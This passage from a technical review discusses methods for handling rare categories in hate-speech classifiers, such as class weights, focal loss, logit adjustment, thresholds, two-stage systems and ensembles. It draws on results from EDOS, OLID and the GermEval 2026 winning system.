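where $N$ is the number of training texts, $K$ the number of categories and $n_k$ the number of texts in category $k$. In *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026), the weights are 2.78 for the 13,097 toxic texts and 0.61 for the 59,674 non-toxic ones. In the eleven-way EDOS task, each condescending explanation would get a weight of 6.57 and each descriptive attack 0.43. The training loss becomes

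$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on category $k$. All categories then count equally, as they do in balanced accuracy, so class weights serve that score directly. They can raise or lower macro-F1, because a weighted classifier assigns more doubtful posts to rare categories and F1 falls with each false positive.

The weights can also lose their effect. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, point out that a model with zero loss on every training text has zero loss whatever the weights are. A large model can come close to zero loss on a few thousand posts. Weights should matter more if training stops earlier, which is the case Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed.

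Teams in the 2023 EDOS competition got mixed results from class weights. In *IUST_NLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Mahmoudi (2023) reports that they raised DeBERTa's macro-F1 on the test set from 0.604 to 0.638 for four categories and from 0.417 to 0.473 for eleven. On the development set, the same weights lowered the four-category score from 0.684 to 0.674 and the eleven-category score from 0.486 to 0.467. The development set has only 486 sexist posts, so a few posts in the rarest subcategories could have reversed the result. On the binary task, Rydelek and colleagues found that weights raised macro-F1 by 0.004 for BERT and 0.009 for RoBERTa-base. Larger models did worse with weights, and so did every model trained on the team's enlarged dataset.

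*Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (Oguntade, 2026) found a bigger benefit from class weights on English posts, 36 percent of which expressed hostility between social or political groups. Without the weights, macro-F1 fell from 0.803 to 0.721. Oguntade attributes the drop to the unweighted model falling back on the majority label, but a model that always predicted that label would score only about 0.39. The comparison also used only one random seed.

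### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the weight of texts that the model already classifies confidently:

$$\mathrm{FL} = -\alpha_k\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as $p$ rises, and $\alpha_k$ is an optional class weight. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017) designed this loss for programs that check up to 100,000 places in an image and find only background in nearly all of them.

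Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 1,000 harmless posts, but only 0.1 for each of 10 threats. With cross-entropy, the threats account for 18 percent of the total loss. With focal loss at the usual setting of $\gamma = 2$, the loss on each harmless post shrinks to a hundredth of its cross-entropy value, and the threats account for 95 percent of the total.

Focal loss emphasises texts that are hard to classify, which aren't always the rare ones. With two categories and no class weights, a model that minimised it perfectly would still choose the more probable label. Focal loss alone therefore targets neither balanced accuracy nor macro-F1, and its effect on false positives is hard to predict. Some hard texts may also be mislabelled. This is a real risk in EDOS, where annotators' mistakes account for some of the errors the leading systems share.

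Focal loss rarely helped in the EDOS competition. In a test on only 100 posts, Rydelek and colleagues saw macro-F1 on four categories rise from 0.668 to 0.680 for the base version of RoBERTa but fall by about 0.01 for two other models. All their models did worse with focal loss on eleven subcategories. Rallabandi and colleagues found no difference on the binary task (0.835 with either loss) and lower scores on the other two tasks. Adding class weights to focal loss didn't help them either.

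In *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) trained BERT on OLID, a dataset of English tweets, three times with each loss. The table gives the average macro-F1 on validation data.

| Task | Share of rarest category | Cross-entropy | Class weights | Focal loss with class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 33.3% | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
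| Aimed at a target or not | 11.8% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.596 |
| Individual, group or other target | 10.3% | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.568 |

The best loss beat cross-entropy by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Scores from repeated cross-entropy runs had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.4 points, so three runs are too few to separate most of these gains from chance.

### Logit adjustment

A logit is a category's score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each category's training share and then picks the highest result:

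$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left[f_k(x) - \tau \log \pi_k\right]$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of category $k$ for text $x$, $\pi_k$ is the category's share of the training data, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. A $\tau$ of 1 is right if the model's probabilities are accurate.

Take the earlier post whose wording was five times as likely in a condescending explanation as in a descriptive attack. With 47 training posts against 717, Bayes' rule gave the descriptive attack a 75 percent chance, which puts its logit ahead by $\log(717/235)$, or 1.12. The logarithms of the two training shares differ by $\log(717/47)$, or 2.73. After the subtraction, the condescending explanation leads by

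$$2.73 - 1.12 = 1.61 = \log 5$$

which corresponds to a probability of 83 percent. The training shares no longer affect the decision, which now depends only on the wording.

Logit adjustment also produces more false positives. If a phrase with this ratio appears in 96 posts, as in the earlier example, the adjusted classifier labels them all as condescending explanations and is wrong about 72. Menon and colleagues show that logit adjustment gives the best possible balanced accuracy if the model's probabilities are accurate. It has no such guarantee for macro-F1.

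Developers can also build the correction into training, with the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+\tau\log\pi_j}}$$

where $y$ is the correct category. The model then learns logits that need no correction afterwards. Unlike class weights, this loss requires a wider margin when a rare label competes with a common one.

Both versions assume that a category's training texts resemble its texts in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this isn't guaranteed when a category has only a few training examples. A label's share of the training data may also not match how strongly the model favours that label, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this bias from the model's own predictions. Contextual calibration similarly estimates a prompted model's bias, but from its predictions on an empty input.

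Combining logit adjustment with another remedy can correct the same skew twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on images in 100 categories. Accuracy on the rarest categories was 18 percent with balanced sampling, 26 percent with logit adjustment and 31 percent with both. But using both reduced accuracy on the most common categories to 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for balanced sampling and 62 percent for logit adjustment, and gave the lowest overall accuracy. Menon and colleagues also used images, and none of the three EDOS teams above tried logit adjustment, so its value for sexism categories is largely untested.

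### A threshold for each category

In a multi-label task, each category has its own probability and can have its own threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends on which score the developer wants to maximize. The best threshold for accuracy is 50 percent. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the category's prevalence, which follows from logit adjustment with two categories.

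The difference is large for a rare category. For example, 100 of 10,000 posts might be threats. A classifier might give 60 posts an 80 percent chance of being a threat, 100 posts a 40 percent chance, 500 posts a 2 percent chance and the rest almost none.

| Score to maximise | Threshold | Threats found | False positives | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 48 | 12 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
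| F1 | 34% | 88 | 72 | 55% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1% | 98 | 562 | 15% | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Lowering the threshold from 34 to 1 percent finds ten more threats but adds 490 false positives. Full class weights or full logit adjustment push a classifier towards the 1 percent threshold, so a developer who wants a high macro-F1 for rare categories usually needs a weaker correction.

Maximising macro-F1 can also set thresholds far too low. If a classifier can't recognise a category at all, the best F1 comes from assigning the category to every text. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they labelled biomedical articles using a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. With thresholds chosen for macro-F1, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles.

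In practice, developers choose thresholds by trial on labelled data. Oguntade first searched for the best common threshold between 0.20 and 0.80, then adjusted each label's threshold by up to 0.15 either way. The labels described the target of hostile posts, such as a political, religious or gender group. On validation data, the search raised macro-F1 from 0.245 to 0.464 for the best English model and from 0.132 to 0.556 for the best Swahili one. Scores on the official test were only 0.341 and 0.498. (The paper repeats some of these figures for a different task, so they may contain errors.)

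Oguntade attributes the drop to differences between the datasets. Another likely cause is what Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse: the threshold that scores best on a small sample does so partly by luck. The English data had 72 posts with the gender or sexual label, so the validation set, a fifth of the data, held about 14 of them. Lipton and colleagues show that in the worst case, where the classifier can't recognise the category, a threshold search is unreliable with fewer than roughly $(1-b)/b^2$ labelled texts, where $b$ is the category's share. For condescending explanations in EDOS, that is about 5,200 sexist posts.

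Part of Oguntade's validation gain may have come from undoing another correction, which weighted each label during training by its ratio of negative to positive examples. With that weight, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability equal to the label's prevalence, which is 2.2 percent for the gender label. A threshold of 0.5 is then right for balanced accuracy but usually too low for F1.

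A threshold can also stop working when the texts change. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, found that the usual methods for correcting a trained model's probabilities rely on the texts coming from the same domain as before. A threshold chosen on Reddit posts may therefore flag too many or too few private messages.

### Detecting harm before naming its type

A two-stage system first decides whether a text is harmful and then sorts the harmful texts by type. The second classifier doesn't have a huge harmless category among its labels, and each stage can have its own loss and threshold. Splitting the task doesn't by itself favour balanced accuracy or macro-F1, because that depends on how the developer trains each stage.

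The drawback is that errors in the first stage carry over to the second. If the first stage finds 90 percent of threats and the second labels 80 percent of those correctly, recall for threats is 72 percent. False positives carry over too, because a second stage trained only on harmful texts has to assign a type of harm to every harmless text it receives. If 1 percent of posts are harmful and the first stage has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, 52 percent of the posts that are assigned a type of harm are harmless.

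Rydelek and colleagues used a similar split for the eleven-way EDOS task, choosing one of the four categories first and then a subcategory within it. On the development set, this beat a single eleven-way classifier for every model they tried. The split reduces the skew for some subcategories more than others. For threats of harm, the largest alternative class becomes incitement, with 254 examples, instead of descriptive attacks, with 717, so the ratio of that class to threats falls from 13 to 4.5. For condescending explanations, the largest alternative is casual slurs, with 637 examples, so the ratio only falls from 15 to 14. The submitted system scored 0.457 on the test set, slightly above the median entry.

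Ren and colleagues compared three separate BERT classifiers, one for each level of labels in OLID, with one model that shared its main layers across all three levels. The separate classifiers scored 7.1 points higher on identifying whether an offensive tweet has a target, the most skewed task, and about 1 point higher on the other two. They had three times as many parameters and took 1.67 times as long to run. The comparison used only one run of each design. Over five other runs, the separate classifier's score on the most skewed task had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

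The paper attributes 19.6 percent of the two-stage errors to the first classifier, but this seems too low. The two stages together misclassified 28.3 percent of the validation tweets, so the first classifier would have misclassified only 5.5 percent of the tweets, which doesn't fit its macro-F1 of 0.77. If it instead misclassified 19.6 percent of all the tweets, it caused about 70 percent of the errors.

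### Combining several classifiers

An ensemble combines several classifiers, either by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. Voting helps if the members make different mistakes. Nine independent classifiers that are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 90 percent of the time, whereas nine copies of the same classifier are still right only 70 percent of the time.

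By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers recall for a category that most members miss. If nine independent classifiers each find 30 percent of threats, a majority vote finds only 10 percent. Voting also removes false positives that only a few members raise, so it tends to raise precision for rare categories while lowering their recall. Its effect on macro-F1 depends on which change is larger.

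Combining models brought only small gains on EDOS. Majority voting raised Rallabandi and colleagues' development scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points over their best single model. Rydelek and colleagues tried many combinations of models and kept the one with the best validation score. For four categories, their choice scored 0.724 on 100 validation posts but 0.623 on the test set, where one of its member models scored 0.642. For the binary task, the ensemble they submitted scored 0.891 in validation and 0.838 on the test set, while another with a lower validation score reached 0.858 on the test set. Khan and colleagues' larger gain from voting is uncertain for a similar reason.

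### The winning system at GermEval 2026

GermEval 2026, a competition on German tweets from a right-wing extremist network, tested most of these methods at once. Its four tasks covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and criminal defamation. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that came first on all four. The table shows the training data for the two tasks with more than two categories.

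| Task | Category | Real tweets | Share | Synthetic tweets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic order | None of these | 13,818 | 87.2% | 0 |
| Democratic order | Legitimate criticism | 1,839 | 11.6% | 0 |
| Democratic order | Agitation against the state | 143 | 0.9% | 400 |
| Democratic order | Calls to overthrow the government | 53 | 0.3% | 144 |
| Violence | None of these | 15,901 | 96.8% | 0 |
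| Violence | Author's own readiness for violence | 74 | 0.5% | 222 |
| Violence | Calls for violence | 197 | 1.2% | 571 |
| Violence | Approval of violence | 102 | 0.6% | 306 |
| Violence | Glorification of violence | 27 | 0.2% | 81 |
| Violence | Other | 130 | 0.8% | 355 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the synthetic tweets from the category definitions and five real examples at a time. The team aimed for 1,000 tweets in each rare category but added at most three synthetic tweets for each real one. The total was 2,634 synthetic tweets, including 555 for defamation.

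Steigerwald and colleagues built each ensemble in four steps:

1. Fine-tune five language models, four with 7 to 14 billion parameters and one with 128 billion. Some versions write the label as text, while others have a classification head trained with focal loss and inverse-frequency class weights.
2. Vary the training data. Generalists learn all four tasks and specialists learn one. For the democratic order and violence, some specialists train without the majority category, so they never answer "none of these".
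3. Use cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains on four and scores the model on the fifth. This gives five versions of each set-up, of which the team keeps the best three.
4. Combine three set-ups, or nine voters, and assign the label with the most votes.

Used alone, a specialist that never predicts "none of these" would wrongly flag every harmless tweet. Voting limits this because the specialist's three versions have only three of the nine votes, so they can't overrule five other voters who agree. But if four of the other six vote for "none of these" and two for "criticism", the specialist's three votes can make "criticism" win by five to four. On the democratic order task, the only one where the winning ensemble included such a specialist, its votes changed 71 percent of the closely contested decisions. Nearly all of these changes replaced "none of these" with a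 rarer label.

Macro-F1 on the test set was 89.6 for calls to action, 83.0 for defamation, 71.6 for the democratic order and 54.8 for violence. The organisers withheld the test labels, so the team couldn't report recall or false positives for each category.

Fine-tuning also clearly beat prompting. Fine-tuning the 128-billion-parameter model raised its macro-F1 by 36 points on the democratic order and 23 on violence compared with the best prompt from an automatic search. These gains are based on the average of the best three of five cross-validation scores; averaging all five gives gains of about 34 and 20 points. The search may have disadvantaged prompting, because it scored prompts on samples with equal numbers of tweets per category, where false positives on harmless tweets had little effect on the score. The team also didn't prompt GPT-5.4 to classify the tweets, so the result may not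 hold for stronger models.

### When better validation scores meant worse test scores

The team made six submissions. The table gives their macro-F1 in cross-validation and on the test, and the size of any specialist trained without the majority category.

| Submission | Specialist without majority category | Democratic order, validation | Democratic order, test | Violence, validation | Violence, test |
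|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 63.6 | 66.9 | 51.6 | 53.4 |
| 2 | None | 68.4 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| 3 | None | 67.2 | 68.7 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 8 billion parameters | 72.4 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 128 billion parameters | 71.7 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 51.1 |
| 6 | 128 billion parameters | 72.2 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 51.1 |

On violence, submissions with higher validation scores tended to have lower test scores (correlation −0.61). The three ensembles with a specialist of this kind had the best validation scores and the worst test scores. With only six submissions, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in five. But validation scores rose by almost 15 points without any improvement on the test, so they were a poor guide to test performance.

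Rare categories make such failures more likely. If glorification was as common in the test set as in training, the test set contained about seven tweets in that category. Classifying one more of them correctly could raise macro-F1 by about 2 points, and the six test scores span only 4.5 points. The team also chose its ensembles by their validation scores, so those scores may be inflated by the same winner's curse that affects a search for thresholds.

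On the democratic order task, submission 4 had the best validation score and the worst test score. Steigerwald and colleagues report that the submission's smaller specialist assigned rare categories too often. They suggest that such a specialist needs a strong model, since the 128-billion-parameter version did well on the same task. But the ensembles also had other members that differed, and the larger specialist didn't help on violence.

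Steigerwald and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between validation and test scores over all tasks and submissions. Most of this correlation reflects differences in difficulty between the tasks, because any reasonable system scores higher on calls to action than on violence. The correlation doesn't show that cross-validation can pick the best ensemble for a given task.

Developing the system also required training 469 models, which took about 4,000 hours of GPU time. An ensemble takes 6 to 13 seconds per tweet if its voters run one after another. That may be acceptable for a second look at flagged posts, but processing all the traffic on a large platform would require a lot of computation.

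The effect of the synthetic tweets alone is unknown. Submission 3 included some models trained without them, and it scored higher than submission 2 on the democratic order and defamation but lower on violence and calls to action. But submission 3 also had twelve voters instead of nine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic tweets. To measure it, the team would have to retrain the winning voters without those tweets and score them on the same test.
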